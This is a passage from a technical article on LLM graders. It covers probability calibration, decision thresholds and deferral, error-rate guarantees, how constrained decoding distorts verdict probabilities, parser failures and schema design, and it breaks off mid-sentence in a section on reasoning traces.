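| Raw probability | Good answers out of 100 | Isotonic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 | 0.60 |
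| 0.90 | 85 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 75 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 0.95 |

The groups at 0.90 and 0.95 are out of order, so both get 0.80. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order, but this flexibility makes it overfit more easily.

With a five-point scale, it's safer to add up the probabilities of the passing scores and then calibrate the sum, because applying a temperature to all five scores can change how the answers rank. At temperature 1, C is more likely than B to get a 4 or 5, but at temperature 0.5, B's probability is 0.71 and C's is 0.69.

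### Choosing a cut-off doesn't require calibration

A developer who only needs the cut-off with the lowest total cost can skip the calibration map and compare cut-offs directly on labelled answers. For the 400 answers above, with a cost of 9 per false acceptance and 1 per false rejection, accepting only answers at 0.99 gives 5 false acceptances and 220 false rejections, a total cost of 265. Rejecting everything gives 315, and every lower cut-off gives at least 415. This comparison uses only the order of the grader's four levels, so labelling them 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same result.

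For the same reason, calibration doesn't make a grader better at telling good answers from bad ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a strictly increasing map, such as temperature scaling or Platt scaling with a positive slope, leaves AUROC unchanged.

Calibration is worth the effort when someone uses the probability itself. If a wrong acceptance comes to count three times as much as a wrong rejection, the threshold becomes 0.75, and the isotonic estimates show at once that answers with a raw probability of 0.90 or more should pass. The relative weight of the two errors can also vary by item, for example when one filter handles both medical and casual questions. The calibrated probabilities can also be used to estimate the number of mistakes. If 1,000 accepted answers have an average calibrated probability of 0.93, about 70 are bad.

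Mixing up the two tasks can make verdicts worse. Suppose a search on labelled data gives a raw cut-off of 0.95, and someone later adds the temperature scaling from the example. The equivalent cut-off is then 0.80, and keeping 0.95 would reject far more answers than intended. Afrin and Shihab saw a related failure when they applied Platt maps from other tasks and kept a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of a decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728, even though the same kind of map improved the probabilities on average by standard measures of error.

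### How many labels it takes

Afrin and Shihab tested calibration with very few labels. Eight small open graders judged 40 of a small model's answers in each of eight tasks, including maths, coding and summarisation. The graders wrote down the probability that each answer was correct, so these are stated probabilities rather than token probabilities. Afrin and Shihab fitted each calibration map to either 24 labels from a different task or 16 labels from the task itself. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). Before calibration, the Brier score averaged 0.414 over 448 combinations of grader, source task and target task.

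| Map | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | 24 from another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | 16 from the same task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 from the same task | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen labels from the task being graded were more useful than 24 from a different task, and the map with a single parameter did best. In about a fifth of the fits on other tasks, Platt scaling failed because its slope fell almost to zero, which gave every answer nearly the same probability.

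Even after the improvement, the best Brier score in the table works out at 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a grader would get by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Temperature scaling helped mostly by pulling wildly overconfident probabilities towards 0.5.

Platt scaling was more useful for better graders when the labels came from the right task. With 16 such labels, it lowered the score from 0.299 to 0.181 for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.232 to 0.180 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Platt maps from other tasks made the scores worse on average for both the four models and Claude. That may be because a bad map does more damage when a grader's probabilities are already decent, though Claude is only one grader with 320 judged answers.

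Combining several graders requires more labels than using one. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared simple weighted combinations of up to seven graders with a table that has a separate entry for every pattern of verdicts. Seven yes-or-no graders can produce 128 patterns, many of which don't appear in a small labelled set. The weighted combinations had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a developer must hold back some labels to choose between the methods.

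Very good results should also be compared with a constant prediction. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports a log loss of 0.016 after calibrating a panel of 38 graders on 350 answer pairs, half of them used for fitting. Whenever the panel picks the wrong answer, it has given the right one a probability of at most 0.5, which adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. An average loss of 0.016 therefore allows mistakes on at most about 2% of pairs, but the panel was wrong on 26% before calibration. The most likely explanation is that the better answer nearly always had the same label in the data, so the fitted map could predict it without using the graders' outputs.

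### One map for every item

A calibration map can be right on average but wrong for particular groups of items. Suppose that among verdicts with a calibrated probability of 0.8, 90% are correct when the grader prefers the shorter answer and 70% when it prefers the longer one. If both cases are equally common, the average is 80%, which matches the calibrated probability. But a threshold of 0.75 would accept all of these verdicts, including those for longer answers, which should not pass because only 70% of them are correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) raises the same problem for reward models, where one score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt.

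*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a correction that depends on both the answers and the grader's stated confidence. The method converts both answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) and uses them to find groups of comparisons where the confidence is systematically too high or too low. The developers tested it with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the grader on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons, fitting the correction on four fifths of each. Log loss fell by about 24% on average and accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points. Corrections that did not use the answers left larger errors in all 14 tests of bias from position, length or model family.

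The rise in accuracy probably means that the method does more than calibrate. The embeddings let the fitted model predict human preferences partly on its own, so some of the gain may have little to do with the grader's confidence. The method also needs many labels. The worst error for groups defined by position was 2.8% on the largest dataset but 13.4% on the smallest, which had about 570 comparisons for fitting. Including the answer order as an explicit input reduced these errors only slightly, to 2.6% and 12.5%.

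### When the data, the prompt or the grader changes

A calibration map describes how one grader, with one prompt, performed on one kind of item, and changing the items can change the map a lot. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) applied Platt scaling to the probability Llama-3.1-8B gave that its own answers were right. The slope was nearly the same on three sets of maths questions (0.53 to 0.57), but the offset ranged from −1.74 to 0.48, a difference large enough to turn a probability of 0.80 into 0.30.

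New items without labels can't reveal the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary tasks in which every item looks the same to the grader, but 25% of the answers are correct in one task and 75% in the other. Any method that sees only unlabelled items must give the same probability in both tasks, so it is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

A change in accuracy isn't a reliable warning either. Suppose half the answers get a probability of 0.25 and half get 0.75, and these numbers are perfectly calibrated. If, on a new task, the answers at 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and those at 0.75 are correct 25% of the time, the overall share of correct answers is still 50%, but every probability is wrong by 50 points. Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test that uses the change in accuracy to reject bad maps. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it rejected only 12.8%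 of the bad maps. A few labels are better used to fit a new map than to test the old one.

An update to the grader can make its calibration wrong even if the grader still ranks answers in the same order. If a new version doubles every answer's log-odds, answers that used to get a raw 0.95 now get 0.997, and the old $T$ of 2.12 turns this into 0.94. These answers now pass the threshold of 0.9, although only 80% of them are good, as before.

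Changing the prompt can have a similar effect, and can also affect how many replies can be parsed. Across rewordings that kept the meaning, the share of replies that Afrin and Shihab could not parse ranged from 2% to 11%. A developer should therefore refit the map after changing the grader, the prompt or the scale, and occasionally collect a few new labels even without having deliberately changed anything.

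### Deferring the uncertain cases

A pipeline can also defer an item to a stronger grader or a person. If a review costs $d$ and always leads to the right decision, accepting is at least as cheap as deferring when $(1-p)\,c_{FA} \le d$, and rejecting is at least as cheap when $p\,c_{FR} \le d$. The pipeline should therefore

$$\text{accept if } p \ge 1 - \frac{d}{c_{FA}}, \qquad \text{reject if } p \le \frac{d}{c_{FR}}$$

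and defer everything in between. With mistakes costing 9 and 1 and reviews costing 0.7, it accepts from 0.92 upwards and rejects at 0.70 or below. If the probabilities in the running example are calibrated, A goes to a reviewer and B and C fail. If a review costs only 0.3, the middle band stretches from 0.30 to 0.97 and all three answers go to review. At a cost of 0.9 the band disappears, which leaves the single threshold of 0.9.

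Many developers find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than to put a number on the harm from each mistake. Jung and colleagues designed a method for pairwise verdicts that takes such a rate, $\alpha$, as an input. It guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that an accepted verdict agrees with the human majority at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. The method starts with a very strict cut-off on the grader's confidence, such as 0.999, and lowers it in small steps. At each step it calculates an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate among the accepted labelled items, and stops before that bound exceeds $\alpha$.

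The bound protects against lucky samples. If $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the sample must contain at least 22 accepted items, even if all of them are agreements. With a true disagreement rate of 10%, 21 agreements in a row would still occur 11% of the time.

Jung and colleagues combined this with a cascade. Mistral-7B judges each comparison first. If its confidence is below its cut-off, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If no grader's confidence reaches its cut-off, the comparison gets no verdict. To measure confidence, they prompted each grader five times with example judgements that imitated different annotators, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo, this reduced the ECE from 0.217 to 0.095.

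They tested the cascade on summaries from the TL;DR dataset and conversations from Chatbot Arena, drawing 500 calibration labels at random 1,000 times.

| Method | Accepted, summaries | Runs meeting 90% agreement | Accepted, conversations | Runs meeting 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, cut-off equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, cut-off tuned without the bound | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
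| Cascade with the bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A cut-off tuned to just meet the target on the labelled items failed about half the time, because the true rate was about as likely to be above the observed rate as below it. With the bound, the method met the target in about 91% of runs, consistent with the guarantee of at least 90% for $\delta = 0.1$. GPT-4-turbo judged only 17.5% of the accepted conversations, but the cascade with five prompts per grader cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every comparison. With one prompt per grader, it cost 0.66 times as much and still accepted 60.9%.

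SCOPE uses a simpler condition. It averages the grader's probabilities over both answer orders and accepts a verdict if the average is far enough from 0.5. It sets the cut-off to accept as many calibration items as possible while allowing at most $\alpha n - 1$ errors among the $n$ accepted. With a target error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, 500 accepted items can include up to 49 errors, and ten accepted items with no errors would also meet the condition.

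SCOPE can make do with ten where Jung and colleagues need 22 because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, not the rate for the set they actually have. Badshah and colleagues used 1,000 calibration labels and 1,000 random splits. The average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four graders on all three benchmarks. An average so close to the limit suggests that many individual splits exceeded it. The share of MT-Bench comparisons that received a verdict depended heavily on the target:

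| Allowed error rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

A guarantee can't make a weak grader useful: at a 5% error rate, Qwen would leave 98% of the comparisons to someone else.

Both guarantees cover the accepted verdicts as a whole, not each one separately. If 90 accepted verdicts each have a 95% chance of being right and another ten each have a 50% chance, the expected error rate is 9.5%, which meets a 10% target. The cost rule with a threshold of 0.9 would not have accepted those ten.

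Both also assume that new items come from the same source as the calibration items. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on conversations with one set of models and testing on conversations with others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs and accepted slightly fewer comparisons. That is encouraging for a leaderboard that keeps adding models, but the test didn't cover a new grader or a new kind of task. Where people disagree about the correct label, either guarantee covers at most agreement with the majority.

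### Keeping the probability after the decision

A log that records only "pass" at a threshold of 0.5 makes answers A, B and C look the same. If the developer later raises the threshold to 0.7, they could tell from stored probabilities that B and C now fail, but not from the labels alone. The provider may have replaced the grader by then, in which case the developer couldn't rerun it to recover the probabilities.

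The raw probability is more useful to keep than the calibrated one, because anyone with new labels can use it to fit a better calibration map. Isotonic regression can map both 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.80, and the grader's original number can't be recovered from that estimate. The record should also include the grader's version, the prompt and the calibration map.

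## Constrained and structured output

Software has to find the verdict in a grader's reply before storing it, averaging it with others or comparing it with a threshold. Developers can ask for a format in the prompt, enforce the format while the model writes, or search the finished text for the verdict. Many pipelines use all three methods, each of which can fail in a different way.

Requesting a format in the prompt makes it more likely but does not guarantee it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* asked graders for a yes-or-no verdict in four formats: at the end, after an explanation; in double brackets; in a JSON object (text with named fields, such as {"verdict": "pass"}) somewhere in the reply; and as JSON with no other text. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably produced the brackets and the JSON object, but only a few consistently produced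 JSON alone. Asking for the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results.

Constrained decoding forces a reply to fit a schema, which is a description of the required fields and their permitted values. Before the model chooses each token, the software blocks every token that would make a fitting reply impossible. Commercial interfaces often call this structured output. A finished reply always fits the schema, but a reply that hits the length limit can break off partway.

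Parsing starts after the model has finished, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. A good parser can recover a verdict from a badly formatted reply, which is why *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for graders, reports both the share of replies that follow the requested format exactly and the share of expected verdicts that its parser could read.

### Masking a one-token verdict

Let $p(t)$ be the probability of token $t$ at the verdict position, and let $V$ be the set of allowed tokens. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

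$$q(t) = \frac{p(t)}{Z} \quad \text{for } t \in V, \qquad Z = \sum_{u \in V} p(u)$$

$Z$ is the valid mass. As with the rescaling described earlier, dividing every allowed token by the same $Z$ keeps the ratios between them.

Suppose a safety grader would start its reply with "safe" with probability 0.03, "unsafe" with 0.01 and "I" with 0.96, usually continuing as "I can't assess this text". Masking turns this into 75% "safe" and 25% "unsafe". The odds are still three to one, but the log now contains a clean label for an item that the grader would almost always have declined to judge. The same happens if the grader would have written "unclear" and the schema has no such label. The refusal would be visible in free text, but with masking it can be detected only from the valid mass, which is 0.04 here.

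Masking preserves the ratios between the allowed tokens, but it can remove some spellings of a verdict and keep others. In an earlier example, "Yes" had probability 0.30, "yes" 0.25 and "No" 0.45. If the schema accepts only "Yes" and "No", the probability of "No" rises to 0.60, although the two spellings of yes had a combined probability of 0.55 before masking.

The labels in the schema should also match the ones in the prompt. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, asked four small Qwen models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it from 94.6% to 94.8% for the fourth. When they instead allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing", without changing the prompt, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points.

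### Why longer verdicts can go wrong

With verdicts of several tokens, masking can change the ratios and even reverse the order. Suppose the allowed verdicts are "safe" and "not safe", and each word is one token. The grader's first token is "safe" with probability 0.30, "not" with 0.50 and something else with 0.20. After "not", the next token is "safe" with probability 0.20. The other 0.80 goes to continuations such as "not sure" and "not enough information". (These numbers are invented.)

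The grader would write "safe" with probability 0.30 and "not safe" with probability 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. Among complete valid answers, "safe" therefore has 75% of the probability and "not safe" has 25%.

Stepwise masking gives a different result. At the first token, it blocks the tokens that begin neither verdict, which have a combined probability of 0.20, and rescales the rest, so "safe" gets 0.30/0.80 = 37.5% and "not" gets 62.5%. After "not", the only allowed token is "safe", so its probability becomes 100%.

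| Reply | Free generation | Rescaling complete answers | Stepwise masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" | 30% | 75% | 37.5% |
| "not safe" | 10% | 25% | 62.5% |
| anything else | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The decoder picks "not" without accounting for the fact that most replies starting with "not" would have ended in something the schema forbids. When it then blocks "sure", it can't go back, so it labels the text unsafe even though the grader would probably have expressed doubt.

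Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. If $Z_t(y)$ is the valid mass at step $t$ on the way to verdict $y$, stepwise masking produces $y$ with probability

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t Z_t(y)}$$

Rescaling complete answers would instead divide every $p(y)$ by the same number, the total probability $P(L)$ of all valid answers. Dividing one result by the other gives the distortion factor:

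$$\frac{q(y)}{p(y)/P(L)} = \frac{P(L)}{\prod_t Z_t(y)}$$

For "safe", the factor is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5, which halves its probability from 75% to 37.5%. For "not safe", it is 0.40/(0.80 × 0.20) = 2.5, which raises its probability from 25% to 62.5%. Masking favours verdicts with steps where the grader assigns most of its probability to invalid tokens.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) described this distortion for code and other output that has to follow a formal grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an extreme example from that work. A model writes five binary digits at random, and the grammar accepts either 00000 or any string that starts with 1. The 17 valid strings are equally likely, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17. Under masking it has a probability of 1/2, because half of all replies start with 0 and masking then forces the remaining digits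 to be 0.

The distortion disappears if the product of the valid masses is the same for every verdict. This is always true of one-token verdicts in a fixed wrapper such as {"verdict": "…"}, because every verdict passes through the same brace, field name and quotation marks. In *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) prove that for any probability of invalid answers, there is some model and some set of allowed answers with a large distortion. They call the bias universal, but the theorem is about the worst case, and a grader that chooses between two one-token labels has no such distortion, however low its valid mass.

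For the same reason, KL divergence can be a misleading measure of the damage for graders. This common measure, which Reddy and colleagues use, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. A masked step with valid mass $Z$ adds $\ln(1/Z)$ to the divergence. The safety grader with a valid mass of 0.04 therefore gets a divergence of 3.2, although the odds between its two labels are exactly right. In the "not safe" example, the divergence is 1.23, but rescaling complete answers would also produce 0.92. Masking one step at a time adds only the remaining 0.31.

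### Corrections

A grader with a handful of verdicts doesn't need a special algorithm. Someone running an open model can calculate the full probability of each verdict and rescale the results to sum to 100%, which gives the 75% and 25% directly. A developer who can't do this can rename the labels so that each is a single token, for example "safe" and "unsafe" if the tokenizer keeps both whole, or A and B.

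Listing every valid answer is impossible for code or database queries, so researchers have developed approximate corrections. One is based on **expected future grammaticality**, the probability that a model writing freely from a given point would finish with a valid answer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) writes it as $c(w_{1:i})$, where $w_{1:i}$ is the text so far. The decoder multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the value of $c$ after that token, and then rescales:

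$$q^*(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1}) \propto p(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1})\; c(w_{1:i})$$

In the example, $c$ is 1 after "safe" and 0.20 after "not". The weights are 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 and 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, so their ratio is again three to one.

Calculating $c$ exactly is hard because it requires covering every possible continuation. ASAp, the algorithm from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, starts with values that are too high and lowers them whenever a sample runs into an invalid continuation. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging.

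Özgü and colleagues estimate $c$ in advance. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 unconstrained outputs, record which are valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the parser's state and the next token. On average, the corrected distributions were four to five times closer to the target, in KL divergence, than those from plain masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long, compared with up to 20 times for ASAp. The tests used logical formulas and database queries. The method needs access to the decoder, so it is of little use with a commercial interface.

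**Importance sampling** corrects complete answers instead of single tokens. Ye and colleagues generate an answer with ordinary masking, multiply the valid masses along its path, and accept the answer with probability equal to that product. If they reject it, they generate another. In the example, masking produces "safe" in 37.5% of attempts and the method accepts 80% of those, so 30% of all attempts end in an accepted "safe". Masking produces "not safe" in 62.5% of attempts and the method accepts 16% of those, or 10% of all attempts. The ratio of "safe" to "not safe" among accepted answers is again three to one.

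This takes 1/0.40 = 2.5 attempts on average, the same as letting the grader write freely and discarding invalid replies. The method improves on discarding when the number of attempts is limited. If it rejects every attempt, it draws a new batch of valid answers and picks one at random, weighted by the same products, so the pipeline always gets a valid verdict.

In **drafting before constraining**, an approach from Reddy and colleagues, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then produces the structured answer in a second pass with the draft in the prompt. In one of their examples, the model must solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ for $x$ and reply with a JSON object that contains only the answer. With plain constrained decoding, it answered 27, the value of $2x-1$, with a probability of 0.46. With a draft, it answered 14, which is correct, with a probability close to 1. Across six models and four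 sets of maths and logic problems, drafting raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the gain to higher valid mass, since a model that has already worked out the answer is more likely to write the opening brace. But the draft also lets the model do intermediate calculations, which probably explains much of the improvement. The other corrections restore the original distribution, whereas drafting replaces it with the distribution that follows from one particular draft. Drafting also can't make up for a missing label. If the draft concludes that there isn't enough information and the schema allows only "safe" and "not safe", the second pass still has to pick one.

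### Does constrained decoding lower accuracy?

Nguyen and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that it doesn't, as long as the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their theorem fixes the prompt $x$ and the reasoning trace $R$, and assumes that the schema allows the correct answer $y^*$. The probability of the correct answer under masking is then

$$q(y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{p(y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t(y^*)} \ge p(y^* \mid x, R)$$

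The inequality holds because each valid mass is at most 1, and dividing a probability by such a number can't make it smaller. If the mask blocks any token with positive probability at any step in generating the correct answer, that answer becomes strictly more likely.

This is the same formula that Reddy and colleagues use to explain the distortion, and the two results are compatible. The correct answer's probability can't fall, but a wrong answer's can rise more. Suppose "safe" is the correct verdict in the example:

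| | Free generation | Stepwise masking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 30% | 37.5% |
| Wrong verdict | 10% | 62.5% |
| No usable verdict | 60% | 0 |
| Accuracy over all items | 30% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy among usable verdicts | 75% | 37.5% |

The theorem is about accuracy over all items, which counts an unusable reply as an error. That measure suits a benchmark where every question needs an answer, but not a filter that sends unusable replies to a person for review. Per 1,000 items like this one, free generation would produce 100 wrong verdicts and 600 reviews, while masking would produce 625 wrong verdicts and no reviews.

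The same reasoning applies to greedy decoding. If unconstrained greedy decoding produces the correct answer in a valid format, masking never changes that answer, because each of its tokens is already the most probable at its step and the mask only removes competitors. But masking can turn an invalid reply into a wrong verdict. In the example, unconstrained greedy decoding starts with "not" and probably continues with an expression of doubt, while constrained greedy decoding returns "not safe".

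Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on school and competition maths and on a letter puzzle. In the puzzle, the model takes the last letter of each of four names and joins them together. The experiments distinguish a format constraint, which only enforces the JSON structure, from a validity constraint, which also uses knowledge about the answer, here that it must have exactly four letters. These are the results on the puzzle when the models reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer:

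| Model | Unconstrained | Format enforced | Format and length enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Enforcing the format barely helped these models because they already followed it. Nearly all of the gain came from giving the decoder the required answer length. A grader's schema rarely contains information that useful, since a list of scores from 1 to 5 rules out only replies that a competent grader seldom gives. The film reviews, where restricting the labels changed almost nothing, are probably a better guide to what a grader would gain.

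Some of the largest gains in the paper also depend on strict scoring. When Gemma 2 9B had to put its reasoning and answer in one JSON object, its accuracy on school maths rose from 0% without the constraint to 86.7% with it. Only 0.2% of its unconstrained replies counted as parseable. Nguyen and colleagues rejected a JSON object if it had other text before it or was inside code-block markers, even if it contained the correct answer. A more tolerant parser would probably have removed much of the difference.

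Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, also separated the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it during decoding, and found that the request causes most of the harm. They tested six open models on maths, science and logic questions in four formats, for a total of 72 combinations. In 39 of these, requiring a format significantly changed accuracy compared with free text. In 36 of the 39, the effect appeared when the prompt asked for the format without enforcing it, and in the other three it appeared only under constrained decoding. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and the constraint by 1.6.

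Lee and colleagues' experiment didn't meet the theorem's conditions, so a small loss from the constraint doesn't contradict the theorem. When a reply didn't parse, they searched the text for the answer, so a correct answer in the wrong format could still count. The mask also applied to the reasoning inside the structured reply, whereas the theorem holds the reasoning fixed. If masking changes the reasoning, the theorem guarantees nothing about the answer.

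Newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, but enforcing the format sometimes lowered it sharply. For GPT-5.4 nano, enforcing XML, another text format for named fields, lowered maths accuracy by 59.4 points, while asking for XML lowered it by 2.7. Enforcing JSON raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Developers should therefore test the exact format they plan to enforce.

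These experiments all tested problem solving, not grading. A grader that reads a finished answer and picks one of five scores has less to work out than a model solving a competition problem, so the effects on its verdicts could be smaller. The effects could also differ in kind, because "I can't tell" is sometimes the right verdict but rarely the right answer to a maths problem.

### Parse failures

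Schemas are useful in practice because software can often fail to find a verdict in free text. In a pilot for the repeatability study described earlier, Ayyagari asked two graders to explain their comparison of two answers and finish with A, B or tie. Software failed to find a verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies but almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. With an enforced schema, the failures nearly vanished, and at least 99.8% of verdicts in the main study were valid for every grader and benchmark.

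The 24% is not typical of the model, however. The failed replies hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching the verdict, although an explanation normally takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes this to the model repeating the same text in a loop, and suspects that the pilot's unusually small reasoning budget triggered it. It isn't obvious why the schema helped, because a model can also repeat itself inside a JSON field until it reaches the limit. Ayyagari suggests that constrained decoding somehow steered the model away from the loop.

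*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found graders that returned valid JSON with nothing useful in it. Such replies pass a syntax check, so the pipeline should also check that the required fields have content.

A parser can also misread a valid verdict. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the parser looked for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", it counted every "INCORRECT" verdict as "CORRECT". The first run recorded 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones, which gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a perfect initial score on trivia questions. The researchers noticed the error because they had already read some of the model's wrong answers. They recommend checking the distribution of verdicts for impossible values before trusting any label.

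Parsers also differ in how they handle a reply that contains more than one verdict. *SLMJury* (2026) tries six kinds of pattern in order, from a boxed verdict to any mention of "correct" or "incorrect", and takes the last match, assuming that the model's final statement is its actual verdict. *PRIMEAPE* treats conflicting verdicts as invalid. Taking the last match yields a verdict for more replies, but it can pick up a word from a closing remark such as "a correct answer would have mentioned the date".

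Developers then have to decide how to count unreadable verdicts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels them "unknown" and scores them as failures. Suppose a grader passes 720 of 1,000 answers, fails 180, and gives no readable verdict on 100. The pass rate is 72% if the unreadable verdicts count as failures and 80% if they are left out. Leaving them out gives a fair pass rate only if they are about equally common among good and bad answers. If they are more common among bad answers, the pass rate will be too high. In either case, developers should report the number of unreadable verdicts with the pass rate.

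### Designing the schema

A model writes the fields of a JSON object one after another, so the explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Otherwise it only justifies a verdict already given. Ayyagari's schema puts the explanation first for this reason, but the study didn't measure how the opposite order would have affected the verdicts.

The reasoning may work better outside the JSON object. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two arrangements on school maths, with constraints in both cases. Llama 3 8B scored 71.8% when it reasoned in a JSON field and 77.8% when it reasoned in free text before writing a short JSON answer. Qwen3.5 9B scored 91.9% and 93.9%, respectively. But Qwen3 8B did slightly better on the letter puzzle with its reasoning inside the JSON. Reasoning in free text added fewer than 15 tokens per reply, whereas a second call to format the answer nearly doubled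 the number of tokens.

A field for a score from 1 to 10 has to let the grader stop after "1" or continue with "0", a problem that a scale from 1 to 5 avoids. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes the general problem for whole numbers in computer code, where the digits alone don't show whether the number is complete. Its solution is to extend the pattern to include the character after the number, so that the model's output determines where the number ends.

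Adding "unclear" to the allowed labels gives the grader a label for doubtful cases. The prompt has to mention the option too, or the grader may put probability on other expressions of doubt, which the mask blocks. In the "not safe" example, adding "unclear" to the schema alone would not affect the 0.80 that follows "not", because once the decoder has chosen "not", "safe" is still the only allowed continuation.

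*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* lets its grader answer "UNCLEAR" when judging whether a model gave up a correct answer under pressure. The researchers exclude these verdicts from the headline count and read them by hand, covering all of them in the pilot and a sample later. They don't test whether the option makes the other verdicts more accurate. A grader could also overuse "unclear" on difficult cases, so developers should compare its "unclear" verdicts with those of human raters who have the same option.

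A schema can also include a field for the grader's stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a prompt to extract answers and confidence from other models' replies. The confidence must be a number from 0 to 1, or "null" if the reply gave none, and the answer can be "ABSTAIN". If the field accepted only numbers, the extracting model would have to make one up when a reply had no number.

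A schema that requires a number guarantees only that the field will contain one. It doesn't make the probabilities a grader states any more reliable than they were in the experiments by Thelwall and Yang and by Lail.

Reading the log-probabilities of a one-token verdict is usually the better option if the interface returns them with structured output. A developer should then check whether they were computed before or after masking. If the probabilities of the allowed labels add up to exactly 1 on every item, even on items the grader refuses when it writes freely, the software has almost certainly masked and rescaled them already.

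## Reasoning before the verdict

Many graders write their reasoning before giving a verdict, either because the prompt asks for an explanation or because their developers trained them to do so. The verdict probabilities then apply only to that one reasoning trace, and a different trace about the same answer could lead to very different probabilities.

### Conditional and marginal verdict probability

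Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the reasoning trace and $v$ the verdict. A pipeline that reads the log-probabilities after the trace gets the conditional probability $p(v \mid x, r)$. The marginal verdict probability is the average of this over all the traces the grader might have written, each weighted by its probability:

$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, r)$$

There are too many possible traces to calculate the sum exactly, but a pipeline can estimate it by sampling some. The result depends on the sampling temperature, which affects how often the grader writes each trace.

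Suppose a grader checks two maths solutions and, for each one, is equally likely to write any of three reasoning traces. The table shows invented probabilities of a pass after each trace.

| Solution | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Marginal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

For the first solution, the grader accepts a doubtful step in two traces and rejects it as an error in the third. Every run looks at least 97% certain, although a third of them reach the opposite verdict. A pipeline that runs the grader once and gets 0.99 can't distinguish the two solutions.

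A filter with the 0.9 threshold from the earlier examples would accept the first solution two times out of three if it ran the grader once, but would always reject it if it used the marginal probability.

The variance of the verdict splits into a part within traces and a part between them:

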